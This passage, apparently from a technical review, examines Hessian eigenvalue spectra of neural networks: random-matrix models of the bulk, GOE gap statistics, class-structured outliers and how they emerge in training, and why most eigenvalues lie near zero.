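Even a one-layer model can depart from the classical laws. Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, studied models that depend on the input $x$ only through $w\cdot x$, as logistic regression does. Their Hessian is

$$H = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,x_i x_i^\top,$$

where $a_i$ is the second derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to $w\cdot x_i$. The inputs are Gaussian, and $p$ and $n$ grow together with ratio $\alpha$. If the entries of $x$ are independent with variance 1, the result of Liao and Mahoney becomes, in the notation of free addition,

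$$z = \frac1g + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{a}{1-\alpha a g}\right].$$

If every $a_i$ is 1, the last term is $1/(1-\alpha g)$ and the spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law. If the curvature varies from example to example, the shape changes, as the table shows for several cases. Liao and Mahoney checked their theory against simulated Hessians with 800 parameters and 6,000 examples.

| Setting | Limiting spectrum |
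|---|---|
| Squared loss, equal input variances | Exactly Marchenko-Pastur |
| Logistic loss, equal input variances | Close to a rescaled Marchenko-Pastur law, but not identical |
| Exponential loss $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$ | No upper edge, because $a$ has no upper limit |
| Squared loss on the squared output $(w\cdot x)^2$ | Many negative eigenvalues and no upper edge |
| Logistic loss, half of the inputs with twice the variance | One bulk |
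| Logistic loss, half of the inputs with four times the variance | Two bulks |

The Hessian spectrum of logistic regression looks nearly classical because the values of $a$ are similar for most examples and never exceed ¼. Liao and Mahoney stress that changing the loss, the model or the input variances can remove this resemblance.

Their model can also produce two kinds of isolated eigenvalue. One comes from a non-zero mean in the data and separates from the bulk once the mean is large enough. The other arises because the curvatures $a_i$ depend on the same inputs that they multiply. It can appear even when the data have mean zero, and it can lie on either side of the bulk.

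Liao and Mahoney suggest that the theory may apply beyond one-layer models, because others have seen several bulks in deep networks. Papyan, for example, found two bulks in $G$ for VGG11, but he traced them to the way gradients group by class, so similar spectra can have different causes. The one-layer results still prove that the Hessian of a model without hidden layers can have a long tail or several bulks.

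### Random matrices that fit better

Granziol looked for other random matrices whose spectra resemble the measured ones. One candidate is a product of several independent random matrices. Products of random numbers vary much more than their factors. If each of five factors is either ½ or 2, the product can range from 1/32 to 32. Multiplying matrices stretches the spectrum in a similar way, so most eigenvalues end up near zero and a few lie far out. The idea suits deep networks, whose derivatives contain products of the weight matrices of successive layers. A product can also have eigenvalues that are exactly zero. For example, a $1{,}000\times10$ matrix times a $10\times1{,}000$ matrix has at least 990 of them.

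For a product of $l$ matrices, Granziol used a density proportional to $|\lambda|^{-2+2/l}$ and reported excellent agreement with $R$ in VGG-16. But the formula comes from non-symmetric matrices, whose eigenvalues spread over the complex plane, while the eigenvalues of $R$ are all real. On the real line, the area under this curve near zero is infinite for two or more factors, so the formula can't be the full density of $R$. Its exponent also never goes below $-2$, while Papyan's fits gave $-2.2$ and $-2.7$. Products may well still be part of the mechanism.

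The other proposal sets most entries of a Wigner matrix to zero at random, leaving an average of $k$ non-zero entries per row. Physicists call this dilution percolation. With $k = 3$, about 5% of the rows are empty, and each contributes a zero eigenvalue. Rows with unusually many entries produce large eigenvalues beyond the edge of the semicircle. If the remaining entries have random signs and equal size, the fourth moment is $2 + 1/k$ instead of the semicircle's 2, because the contribution from walks that cross the same link four times no longer vanishes.

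Simulated spectra of diluted matrices looked more like network spectra, and those of products of diluted matrices looked closer still. Granziol then checked how sparse the Hessian of VGG-16 is. In the rows he sampled, about 8% of the entries were smaller than $10^{-8}$, roughly the precision of the GPU, and about 84% were smaller than $10^{-6}$. Even if only the remaining 16% count as non-zero, each row still has more than two million non-zero entries, far too many for random dilution alone to change the spectrum's shape. He concluded that sparsity matters but doesn't determine the spectrum by itself.

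*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) proposes a more general family of eigenvalue densities for trained networks, including those of their Hessians. A parameter $\kappa$ describes the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues, and the tail becomes heavier as $\kappa$ decreases. The paper mainly aims to explain where heavy tails come from, and it suggests that one source is data whose covariance has a heavy-tailed spectrum.

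### Gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues

Wigner's model gave the wrong overall density of energy levels for atomic nuclei but the right gaps between them. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, asked whether the same is true of neural networks.

The GOE's density for these gaps, $\frac{\pi}{2}s\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}$, is known as the Wigner surmise. It is exact for $2\times2$ matrices and very accurate for larger ones. A symmetric matrix with diagonal entries $a$ and $c$ and off-diagonal entry $b$ has two eigenvalues, and the gap between them is

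$$\sqrt{(a-c)^2 + (2b)^2}.$$

In the GOE, $a-c$ and $2b$ are independent Gaussian numbers with the same variance. The gap is therefore the distance of a random point in the plane from the origin, and scaling its average to 1 gives the surmise. Very small gaps are rare because they require both $a \approx c$ and $b \approx 0$. Under the surmise, only 0.8% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average. If the eigenvalues were independent of one another, the gap density would be $e^{-s}$ and that share would be 9.5%.

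Gaps are smaller where eigenvalues are more crowded, so the effect of the overall density has to be removed before comparing them. Unfolding does this by replacing each eigenvalue with the expected number of eigenvalues below it, which makes the average gap 1 everywhere. Baskerville and colleagues computed Hessians on many batches of 64 examples. They estimated the expected number by pooling the eigenvalues from two thirds of the batches, then used the estimate to unfold the eigenvalues from the remaining third.

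They also used a statistic that needs no unfolding, the ratio $r$ of one gap to the gap before it. The local density affects both gaps about equally and cancels out. For the GOE, the density of this ratio is close to

$$\frac{27\,(r+r^2)}{8\,(1+r+r^2)^{5/2}}.$$

Lanczos can't resolve individual gaps between eigenvalues in the bulk, so Baskerville and colleagues used networks small enough that they could compute every eigenvalue. On MNIST, they tested a logistic regression with 7,850 parameters and two networks with 9,860 and 20,060 parameters. They also tested a classifier on top of a fixed ResNet-34, a small convolutional network, and a network that predicted bicycle rentals from 13 features. None of the densities they plotted was a semicircle, but the gaps closely matched the GOE. Neither training nor the choice between training and test data made a visible difference. For the bicycle network,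 $G$ gave the same result as the Hessian.

Zero eigenvalues are a weak point of this evidence. They spoil the fit to the surmise, so Baskerville and colleagues discarded every eigenvalue smaller than $10^{-20}$ in magnitude. In the largest MNIST network, this removed between 29% and 40% of the eigenvalues, depending on the batch. Each of the network's ten first-layer units has 785 parameters, but its outputs on a batch of 64 images depend on at most 64 directions among them. Changes in the other 721 directions have no effect, so at least 7,210 of the 20,060 eigenvalues, or 36%, should be exactly zero. When the cut-off removed fewer than that, some of the remaining values must have been rounding errors, which can produce GOE-like gaps themselves. The gap ratios from full datasets are less vulnerable, and they matched the GOE equally well.

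We can infer little about the rest of the spectrum even from a perfect match with GOE gaps. Baskerville and colleagues simulated Hessians of Gaussian random functions and added outliers or extra zero eigenvalues to some of them. The gap ratios were indistinguishable even though the densities varied widely. They also suggest that GOE gaps mean the dynamics of training can't reduce to a simpler set of equations, which seems premature because untrained networks had the same gaps. They advise that theorists should assume GOE behaviour for neighbouring eigenvalues but not for the overall density, and *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) repeats this advice.

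### Predictions that don't need a semicircle

The spin-glass theorems need more than a semicircular density, because their bound of order $e^{-cN^2}$ on critical points above the threshold relies on Gaussian entries with equal variances. General Wigner matrices also follow the semicircle law, but Granziol points out that their known convergence rate, $N^{-1/4}$, is much too slow to replace that bound. Negative outliers are also a problem, because the predicted layers of minima and low-index saddles depend on where the few lowest eigenvalues lie. These objections mean that the proofs don't apply to real networks, but the conclusions could still be true for other reasons.

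Pennington and Bahri's predictions depend more on the bulk's shape, since they calculated the share of negative eigenvalues from the density itself. Their 3/2-power law needs a bulk whose edge crosses zero as the loss rises, and a bulk that already peaks at zero has no such edge.

The positions of large outliers depend much less on the shape of the bulk. In 2022, Baskerville and colleagues modelled the Hessian of a minibatch as the Hessian for the whole data distribution plus random noise. Suppose that the first matrix has only a few non-zero eigenvalues, and let $\theta$ be a large one. The minibatch Hessian then has an outlier near

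$$\theta + r(1/\theta) \approx \theta + m + \frac{v}{\theta},$$

where $r$ is the R-transform of the noise, and $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of its eigenvalues. If the noise is a Wigner matrix, $m = 0$ and $v = \sigma^2$. For any other shape, the corrections to the right-hand side shrink as $1/\theta^2$ or faster. The derivation requires the eigenvectors of the noise to be spread evenly over all directions, but it doesn't require a semicircle.

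Baskerville and colleagues tested a slightly more general formula on the five largest outliers of three networks, across a range of minibatch sizes. It fitted all three very well before training. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, the fit worsened early in training but was good again at the end. For VGG-16, it was reasonable until about epoch 225 but had failed almost completely by epoch 300. For a small MNIST network, it was already poor after one epoch. The fitted mean $m$ started near zero and generally grew during training. This is odd because random minibatches are unbiased, so their noise should average to zero. The fit may therefore have absorbed some other effect.

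Nobody has proved that the noise in real networks has evenly spread eigenvectors, or that their Hessians meet the conditions of the determinant theorem behind the argument about saddles. Baskerville and colleagues consider a proof of the underlying random-matrix laws out of reach for the Hessian of any deep network, and expect the first progress to come from networks with random, untrained weights.

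## Where do the outliers come from?

The positions of large outliers depend little on the shape of the bulk, so we can look for their cause without a correct law for the bulk. In classifiers, outliers arise mainly because examples of the same class have similar gradients, which concentrates the curvature of $G$ in about one direction per class. Depth and the choice of unit can also produce outliers, and some appear only after the network starts to learn its task.

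### Why similar gradients produce large eigenvalues

Let $g_{i,k}$ be the gradient that example $i$ would have if its label were class $k$, whatever its real label. Under cross-entropy this is $J_i^\top(q_i - e_k)$, where $e_k$ has a 1 in place $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $\operatorname{diag}(q_i) - q_iq_i^\top$ is the covariance of $e_k$ when class $k$ has probability $q_{i,k}$, so

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^C q_{i,k}\; g_{i,k}\,g_{i,k}^\top .$$

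Each term has rank one, so it has a single non-zero eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of the sum depend on the terms' directions. If 1,000 vectors $g$ of length 1 all point the same way, the average of their matrices $gg^\top$ has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to 1. If the vectors are all perpendicular to each other, the average has 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.001. The eigenvalues sum to 1 in both cases.

Real gradients lie somewhere in between. Suppose that there are three classes with 1,000 vectors each, in a space of 1,000 parameters. Each vector is its class mean $m_c$, of length 1, plus independent noise whose squared length also averages 1. The average of $gg^\top$ is then close to

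$$\tfrac13\big(m_1m_1^\top + m_2m_2^\top + m_3m_3^\top\big) + \text{noise}.$$

If the means are perpendicular, the first part has three eigenvalues of 0.33. The noise follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with $\sigma^2 = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1/3$, so its bulk ends at about 0.0025. The three outliers are more than 100 times larger, even though the noise contributes half the total curvature.

If the means aren't perpendicular and every pair has the same cosine $\rho$, the first part has one eigenvalue $(1+2\rho)/3$, whose eigenvector $m_1+m_2+m_3$ points along the global mean, and two eigenvalues $(1-\rho)/3$.

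| Cosine $\rho$ between class means | Eigenvalue along the global mean | Other two eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

For $C$ classes, one eigenvalue is $(1+(C-1)\rho)/C$ and the other $C-1$ are $(1-\rho)/C$. The same class structure can therefore give $C$ equal outliers, one large outlier with $C-1$ smaller ones, or only $C-1$ outliers. This may be why some published counts are off by one.

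### Papyan's decomposition of $G$

Researchers often called $G$ a covariance of gradients. Papyan (2019) pointed out in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers* that $G$, unlike a covariance, is computed without subtracting the mean. The outliers come from the gradient means that remain in $G$.

He sorted the vectors $g_{i,k}$ by the true class $c$ of the example and the would-be label $k$. This gives $C^2$ groups, such as all the pictures of dogs treated as if their label were "cat". The averages of the groups with the same true class form a cluster, and the centre of that cluster is the class mean. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, used a slightly different version to split $G$ exactly:

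$$G = G_{\text{class}} + G_{\text{cross}} + G_{\text{within}} + G_{\text{correct}} .$$

$G_{\text{class}}$ contains the class means, $G_{\text{cross}}$ the spread of the group averages around their class mean, and $G_{\text{within}}$ the spread of single examples within each group. $G_{\text{correct}}$ contains the average gradients for the correct labels, which are close to zero once training has converged. Papyan expects the same pattern in the spectra of activations, gradients and several other quantities:

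| Feature of the spectrum | Cause | Predicted number | With 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest outlier | Global mean | $1$ | 1 |
| Main group of outliers | Differences between class means | $C-1$ | 9 |
| Smaller outliers, or a "mini-bulk" | Differences between cross-class means | $C(C-1)$ | 90 |
| Main bulk | Spread within groups | The rest | The rest |

The third count is approximate. Each of the ten classes has nine wrong labels, and subtracting the average over those nine leaves eight independent directions per class, so $G_{\text{cross}}$ contributes at most 80 eigenvalues.

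The last layer of a network shows why the cross-class eigenvalues are smaller. The gradient for a weight is the activation that enters it times the error at its other end, so examples with similar activations and similar errors have similar gradients. In the last layer, the errors are simply $q - e_k$. Suppose that all examples of a class produce the same activations, a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to those of the other classes. Suppose also that the network gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to the right class and spreads $\varepsilon$ evenly over the others. The last layer's part of $G$ then has the eigenvalues

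$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{C-1}\ \ (C\text{ times}),\qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{C(C-1)}\ \ (C(C-2)\text{ times}),$$

and the rest are zero. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, there are ten eigenvalues of 0.01 and eighty of 0.0011. The large ones belong to changes that trade the right class against all the others, and the small ones to changes that trade one wrong class against another. Variation within each class would add a bulk.

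The grouping by true class develops during training. Papyan trained two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, on ImageNet for 350 epochs. The group averages clustered first by would-be label, then by true class from around epoch 18 in ResNet50 and epoch 10 in VGG16. The last-layer formula suggests that the early clustering occurs because an untrained network has similar activations and predictions for every class, so only the would-be label distinguishes the groups. The epoch numbers are rough because Papyan read them from two-dimensional pictures that distort distances.

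If the class means cause the outliers, the outliers' sizes should be predictable from the means alone. Papyan predicted them from the $C\times C$ table of dot products between class means, which takes far less computation than finding eigenvalues of $G$. He tested three architectures on three datasets, with 20 training-set sizes from 10 to 5,000 examples per class. For each combination he kept the best of 100 learning rates, for a total of 18,000 training runs. The predictions were slightly too low. They can't be too high, because the parts of $G$ they leave out have no negative eigenvalues.

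### Knock-out tests

In his 2020 paper, Papyan also attributes features of the spectrum to parts of the matrix by removing one part at a time. Each removal, or knock-out, either subtracts the part or projects away all the directions it spans. If a feature visibly disappears, he concludes that the removed part caused it. He had used this method to trace the outliers of the full Hessian to $G$ and most of its bulk to $R$.

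He then applied the test to $G$ itself, in a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10 with 136 examples per class. On a logarithmic scale, the spectrum of $G$ had three separate groups of eigenvalues. Removing $G_{\text{class}}$ eliminated the ten outliers on the right, removing $G_{\text{within}}$ eliminated the main bulk in the middle, and removing $G_{\text{cross}}$ eliminated a small group on the left. Removing $G_{\text{correct}}$ had no clear effect.

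The test is partly circular, since subtracting the class means necessarily removes any eigenvalue that depends on them. But it rules out the spread within groups as the source of the outliers, because outliers from that source would have remained after the subtraction. The cross-class result supports the cause listed in the table but not the listed position. Papyan's general pattern places the mini-bulk above the main bulk, but in this network it was below. Longer training moved the two bulks further apart and more training data merged them, so in many networks the mini-bulk's eigenvalues won't be visible as outliers.

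A recent count of outliers is less informative than it looks. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports the top ten eigenvalues of a ResNet-50 trained on ten classes. Eight were clearly separate from the bulk, the ninth was about zero and the tenth was slightly negative, which the paper presents as consistent with $C-1$ outliers. But the values come from a single Lanczos run with $m = 10$, which gives only ten Ritz values. Some of those have to represent the bulk, so the run could hardly have found more than eight or nine outliers. According to the paper, the global mean should also give the smallest outlier, while Papyan expects it to give the largest. Either can happen, depending on the sign of $\rho$.

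### Fort and Ganguli's random model

Outliers can arise from even less structure than Papyan's decomposition contains. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, measured the gradients of individual logits. The gradients of the same logit pointed in similar directions for different examples, and were slightly more similar when the examples belonged to that logit's class. The gradients of different logits were nearly perpendicular. This was true before and after training, in fully connected and convolutional networks, and with ReLU and tanh units.

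They therefore wrote the gradient of logit $k$ as a mean $m_k$, the same for all examples, plus noise. Leaving out $R$, the Hessian becomes

$$\sum_{k,l=1}^C P_{kl}\,m_k m_l^\top + \text{noise},\qquad P = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\operatorname{diag}(q_i) - q_iq_i^\top\big).$$

Fort and Ganguli drew the means, the noise and the logits as independent Gaussian numbers, without using data or a network. With 10 classes, 300 examples and 1,000 parameters, the simulated spectrum had a bulk and nine outliers. The formula implies nine outliers because each row of $P$ sums to zero, so one of its ten eigenvalues is zero.

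Fort and Ganguli also say that mean logit gradients of unequal length give a tenth outlier, but they don't show the data. That claim is hard to reconcile with their formula, because its first term has rank at most nine whatever the lengths are. A tenth outlier can arise in Papyan's decomposition, where the mean gradient of a logit also depends on the true class. Fort and Ganguli's model lacks that dependence, so it has no cross-class groups and can't produce a mini-bulk.

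The model does explain why the largest eigenvalue can rise and then fall during training. In a small convolutional network, the logits' gradients grew longer as training went on, which makes the outliers larger. The predictions also became more confident, which shrinks $P$ and makes the outliers smaller. If a two-class network goes from undecided to 99% sure, the gradients have to become five times longer to keep the outliers the same size. In the simulations, the growth of the gradients had the larger effect at first, and the growing confidence had the larger effect later.

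### Depth and other causes

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, proved that a network can have two separate groups of eigenvalues even when the data favour no direction. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by $L$ weight matrices one after another, with no nonlinearity between them. The inputs are whitened, so they vary equally in all directions, and the target is a linear map that passes on $r$ directions at equal strength and discards the rest. The initial weights are balanced across the layers, and the loss is squared error.

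At the end of training $R$ vanishes, and the curvature depends on how many layers can produce a given change in the overall map. For a change that takes one of the $r$ used input directions to one of the $r$ used output directions, all $L$ layers can contribute. Only the first layer can make the network respond to an unused input direction, and only the last can make it write to an unused output direction. No single layer can connect an unused input to an unused output. With $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, this gives

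- $r^2$ eigenvalues equal to $L$,
- $(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}} - 2r)\,r$ eigenvalues equal to 1,
- and zeros for the rest.

The smallest case is the two-parameter network $w_1w_2$, with $L = 2$ and $r = 1$. Its eigenvalues at $(1,1)$ are 2 and 0, as predicted. In a simulation with three layers, 10 inputs, 16 outputs and $r = 4$, Deng and colleagues found the predicted groups of 16 and 72 eigenvalues, with a ratio of about 3 between the eigenvalues in the two groups. When they repeated the experiment with tanh after each layer, the ratio still followed the depth from two to seven layers.

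The result proves, as intended, that a gap doesn't require uneven data, but the paper's title overstates the result. The task still matters, because if the target uses every input and output direction, so that $r = d_{\text{in}} = d_{\text{out}}$, the lower group is empty and there is no gap between non-zero eigenvalues. A ratio equal to the depth is also small compared with the range that Meterez and colleagues measured in a language model with 12 blocks of layers, whose eigenvalues span at least six orders of magnitude. The upper group also contains $r^2$ eigenvalues rather than one per class.

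Rectifier units can add an outlier before training. Their outputs are never negative, so activations on different examples share a positive part. If 20 rectifier units receive independent standard normal inputs, the average of $hh^\top$, where $h$ is the vector of their outputs, has one eigenvalue of about 3.5 and 19 of about 0.34. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise traces a large outlier in a two-layer rectifier network to the mean gradient. *The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking* (Arjevani, 2026) gives a more general account, which treats both the bulk and the outliers as remnants of a symmetry that a nearby reference network has exactly.

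### Why a language model's head lies in its last layer

With small and medium minibatches, the head of the spectrum in Meterez and colleagues' language model has about one eigenvalue per token, and its eigenvectors lie mostly in the unembedding layer. That layer has about 8.4 million of the model's 168 million parameters, so an eigenvector spread evenly over the model would have only 5% of its squared length there.

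The earlier calculation for the last layer of a classifier gives one large eigenvalue per class, and the unembedding is a last layer with one class per token. Meterez and colleagues similarly connect the unembedding to neural collapse, a pattern in trained classifiers where the last layer's inputs cluster tightly around their class means. They argue that under neural collapse the unembedding layer's Hessian lines up with the coordinate axes, which would explain how Adam can cancel its curvature by rescaling each coordinate separately.

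Class structure is a plausible cause here, but the evidence is limited to the head's size and location and doesn't include a knock-out test. Unlike the classes of a standard image dataset, tokens vary widely in frequency. If the class means are perpendicular, each one gives an eigenvalue proportional to its class's share of the examples. The eigenvalues in the head should therefore decrease from common tokens to rare ones instead of forming a tight group.

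### How outliers emerge during training

Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) proved in *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* that, for two simple tasks, the weights and the outlier eigenvectors come to lie in the same few directions. In the first task, a one-layer classifier separates Gaussian clouds, one for each class. Their simulation used 10 clouds in 1,000 dimensions, with each centre 1 unit from the origin and a typical point 10 units from its centre. From the start of training, the top ten eigenvectors of each class's block of the Hessian lie close to the space spanned by the ten centres. The randomly initialised weights do not start close to this space, but they move into it within a number of steps proportional to the dimension. The proof requires sufficiently low noise and enough data.

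In *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025), Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues worked out exactly where the bulk and the outliers lie for clouds of any fixed width. If the noise is low enough, each class's block starts with one outlier per cloud, all equal. (A later section gives the formula for the outlier threshold.) As soon as training begins, the outlier belonging to the class's own centre rises and the others fall, while the bulk hardly changes.

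This split follows from the weights $q_c(1-q_c)$ in the block for class $c$. With ten classes, the weight starts at 0.09 for every example. Once the network assigns class $c$ a probability of 30% on examples from that class and 5% on other examples, the weights are 0.21 and about 0.05, respectively.

The second task of the 2023 paper has four clouds but only two classes. The clouds are centred at $\mu$, $-\mu$, $\nu$ and $-\nu$, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are perpendicular, and the two clouds on each axis share a label. No one-layer network can separate these classes, so Ben Arous and colleagues used a hidden layer of rectifier units. At the start, the second layer's block had a single outlier because the units' outputs were positive. As the first layer learned to respond to the clouds, the average activations for each cloud grew until four outliers separated from the bulk.

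The number of outliers thus matched the number of clusters the network had learned to tell apart, which was twice the number of labels. Sometimes training produced a poor classifier that recognised only one, two or three of the clusters, and then there were fewer outliers. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest using the number of outliers to decide when to stop training, though this requires knowing in advance how many clusters the data contain.

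An outlier can also appear before the network has learned the direction it corresponds to. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks whose targets depend on only a few hidden directions of a random input. One example is phase retrieval, where the target is $z^2$ and $z$ is the input's component along a hidden direction. Since $z$ and $-z$ give the same target, the first gradient steps contain almost no information about that direction. Montanari and Wang proved that when the input dimension is large, the weights are still nearly perpendicular to the hidden direction after any fixed number of steps.

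The Hessian at that point can nevertheless reveal the hidden direction if there are enough examples per input dimension. It then has a negative outlier whose eigenvector partly aligns with that direction. This outlier must come from $R$ because it is negative. The loss curves downwards along the eigenvector, so gradient descent amplifies the tiny component that the weights have along it by chance. With too few examples, no eigenvector of the Hessian aligns with the hidden direction.

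For phase retrieval with a single hidden unit, the predicted threshold for gradient descent to succeed is about 6.0 examples per input dimension. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, randomly initialised networks began to succeed at about that point. The best known spectral method needs only 0.5 examples per dimension, about a twelfth as many.

The same mechanism can produce grokking, in which a network's performance on new data improves abruptly long after its training loss has fallen. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, the network first fitted its training data without learning the hidden direction. It then learned it, and the gap between training and test loss closed.

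The delay is longer near the threshold because the outlier is closer to the bulk. In 5,000 dimensions, a random component starts at about 1/70 of the weights' length. If it gains 10% per step on the other components, it takes about 45 steps to catch up, but at 1% per step it takes about 430. Montanari and Wang proved that the outlier appears at the threshold, but only a heuristic argument and simulations connect the outlier to the later learning.

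## Why are most eigenvalues close to zero?

Some of the eigenvalues in the bulk are exactly zero, and others are only close to it. If an eigenvalue is zero, a small move along its eigenvector leaves the gradient unchanged to first order. Counting the training examples is the quickest way to show that such directions exist, but this argument applies only to $G$ and fails for many networks. Two other causes seem to matter more: many parameters are redundant, and the remaining errors are small.

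### Too few examples

Under cross-entropy, each training example contributes $J^\top(\operatorname{diag}(q)-qq^\top)J$ to $G$. The $C \times C$ matrix in the middle sends the all-ones vector to zero, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Its rank is therefore at most $C-1$, and $n$ examples give

$$\operatorname{rank} G \le n(C-1).$$

VGG11 has 28 million parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each image adds a matrix of rank at most nine to $G$, so $G$ has at most 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues, and at least 98% of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. Sagun and colleagues used this argument for networks with a single output, where each example adds a matrix of rank one.

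Even for VGG11, the bound leaves much of the spectrum unexplained. It does not constrain $R$, to which Papyan traced most of the bulk, and $R$ can have non-zero eigenvalues in directions where $G$ has none. The bound also allows $G$ up to 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues, but only about ten stand out.

In other networks the bound is nearly useless. The ResNet-32 that Ghorbani and colleagues measured had 460,000 parameters, so with the same 50,000 images the bound guarantees that only about 2% of $G$'s eigenvalues are zero. Yet more than 99.99% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were close to zero through most of training. For the language model of Meterez and colleagues, with 10 million tokens and a vocabulary of 8,192, the bound is nearly 500 times the number of parameters, so it doesn't guarantee that any eigenvalues are zero.

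Sagun and colleagues found that the Hessian stays nearly singular when there are about as many parameters as examples. Arjevani later found a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero even with far more examples than parameters. This bulk also persists in the Hessian of the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution rather than a finite set of examples.

### A bulk without a single zero

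A small network shows how the bulk can form without any loss of rank. In *Closed Form of the Hessian Spectrum for Some Neural Networks*, Singh and Hofmann (2024) found every Hessian eigenvalue of a network with one input $x$, $m$ hidden units and one output. In the linear version, the hidden units have incoming weights $a$ and outgoing weights $b$, both vectors of length $m$, and the output is $f = (a\cdot b)\,x$.

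Take squared loss and one example with $x = 1$, and write $e = f - y$ for the error. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} b\\ a\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} b\\ a\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top},\qquad R = e\begin{pmatrix} 0 & I\\ I & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$R$ swaps the two halves of a vector and multiplies the result by $e$. It therefore has the eigenvalue $e$ for every vector of the form $(u,u)$ and $-e$ for every vector of the form $(u,-u)$, which makes $m$ eigenvalues of each sign. $G$ has rank one and affects only one direction in each group. The other $m-1$ eigenvalues in each group stay at $e$ and $-e$, and the last two are

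$$\tfrac12\Big(S \pm \sqrt{S^2 + 4e^2 + 8ef}\Big),\qquad S = |a|^2+|b|^2 .$$

Suppose there are 100 hidden units, the target is 1, the output is 0.9, and $S = 4$. The Hessian has 99 eigenvalues at $0.1$, 99 at $-0.1$, and two more near 3.96 and 0.04. None of these 200 eigenvalues is zero, although $G$ alone has 199 zero eigenvalues. A coarse histogram would show a bulk around zero and one outlier near 3.96.

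The bulk is narrow here because the error is small. If the output were 0 with the same $S$, the two groups would be at $\pm1$ and the outlier at 4.24, so the bulk would hardly look concentrated. At an output of 0.99 the groups are at $\pm0.01$, and with a perfect fit only one non-zero eigenvalue remains, equal to 4. (Singh and Hofmann call the last two eigenvalues an outlier pair, but at an output of 0.9 the smaller one lies between the two groups.)

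With many examples, the average of input times error replaces $e$ in the two groups. This average is zero at the best linear fit, even if the data are noisy and the individual errors are large. Small errors are therefore sufficient but not necessary for a narrow bulk in this network. Arjevani shows more generally that $R$ vanishes from the expected loss if the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs averages to zero at every input. For a classifier, this holds when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A classifier can therefore be uncertain about many examples from two overlapping clouds of points even when $R$ is absent from the expected loss.

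Singh and Hofmann also solved the version with rectifier units. With one input and no biases, each unit is active only for positive inputs or only for negative ones. The Hessian then splits into two blocks, each with the same form as in the linear case.

### Redundant parameters

Exact zeros appear once a network has several inputs and outputs. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, counted them in deep linear networks. Let $m_0,\dots,m_L$ be the widths of all layers, from the inputs to the outputs, and let $q$ be the smallest of them. If the inputs vary in every direction and every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, then

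$$\operatorname{rank} G = q\,(m_0 + m_L - q).$$

A linear network's output depends only on the product of its weight matrices. The formula gives the number of independent ways to change that product while keeping its rank at $q$. All other changes to the weights leave the product unchanged, so $G$ has no curvature in those directions.

$R$ is different because it registers some of these changes as long as errors remain. For the full Hessian, the number of zero eigenvalues is

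$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}(m_l - q)(m_{l+1}-q),$$

which is the number of parameters in a network whose layers are all narrower by $q$. Singh and colleagues found this formula by experiment. What they proved is an upper bound on the rank, which in the usual case exceeds the experimental formula by only $q^2$.

For example, a linear network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs has 1,794,000 weights. The formula predicts that 1,746,360 eigenvalues, or 97.3%, are zero. If the network then fits its data perfectly, $R$ disappears and the rank falls from 47,640 to 7,840, which leaves 99.6% at zero. Doubling the width of both hidden layers roughly triples the number of weights but less than doubles the rank at the start of training. Once the inputs vary in every direction, adding more examples doesn't change the number of these zeros.

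The one-input network has a smallest width of 1, so the formula predicts no zero eigenvalues, which matches the 200 non-zero eigenvalues above. Training can reduce the rank further by finding weights of lower rank. In the simulation by Deng and colleagues, full-rank weights would have given $G$ 160 non-zero eigenvalues, but the trained map had rank 4 and only 88 of the 920 eigenvalues were non-zero.

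Singh and colleagues tested their formulas on images shrunk to 64 pixels, so they could compute whole Hessians in 64-bit arithmetic. The predicted ranks were exact for linear networks of many widths and depths. With tanh units, many of the zero eigenvalues became tiny but non-zero, and the spectrum still dropped at about the predicted rank. For a network with layers of 30 and 20 rectifier units, they reconstructed the Hessian from only the predicted number of top eigenvectors, with an error of 0.002%. That test is lenient because a few large eigenvalues account for most of such a matrix, so the drop in the tanh spectrum is better evidence that the rank formulas for linear networks also roughly hold for nonlinear ones.

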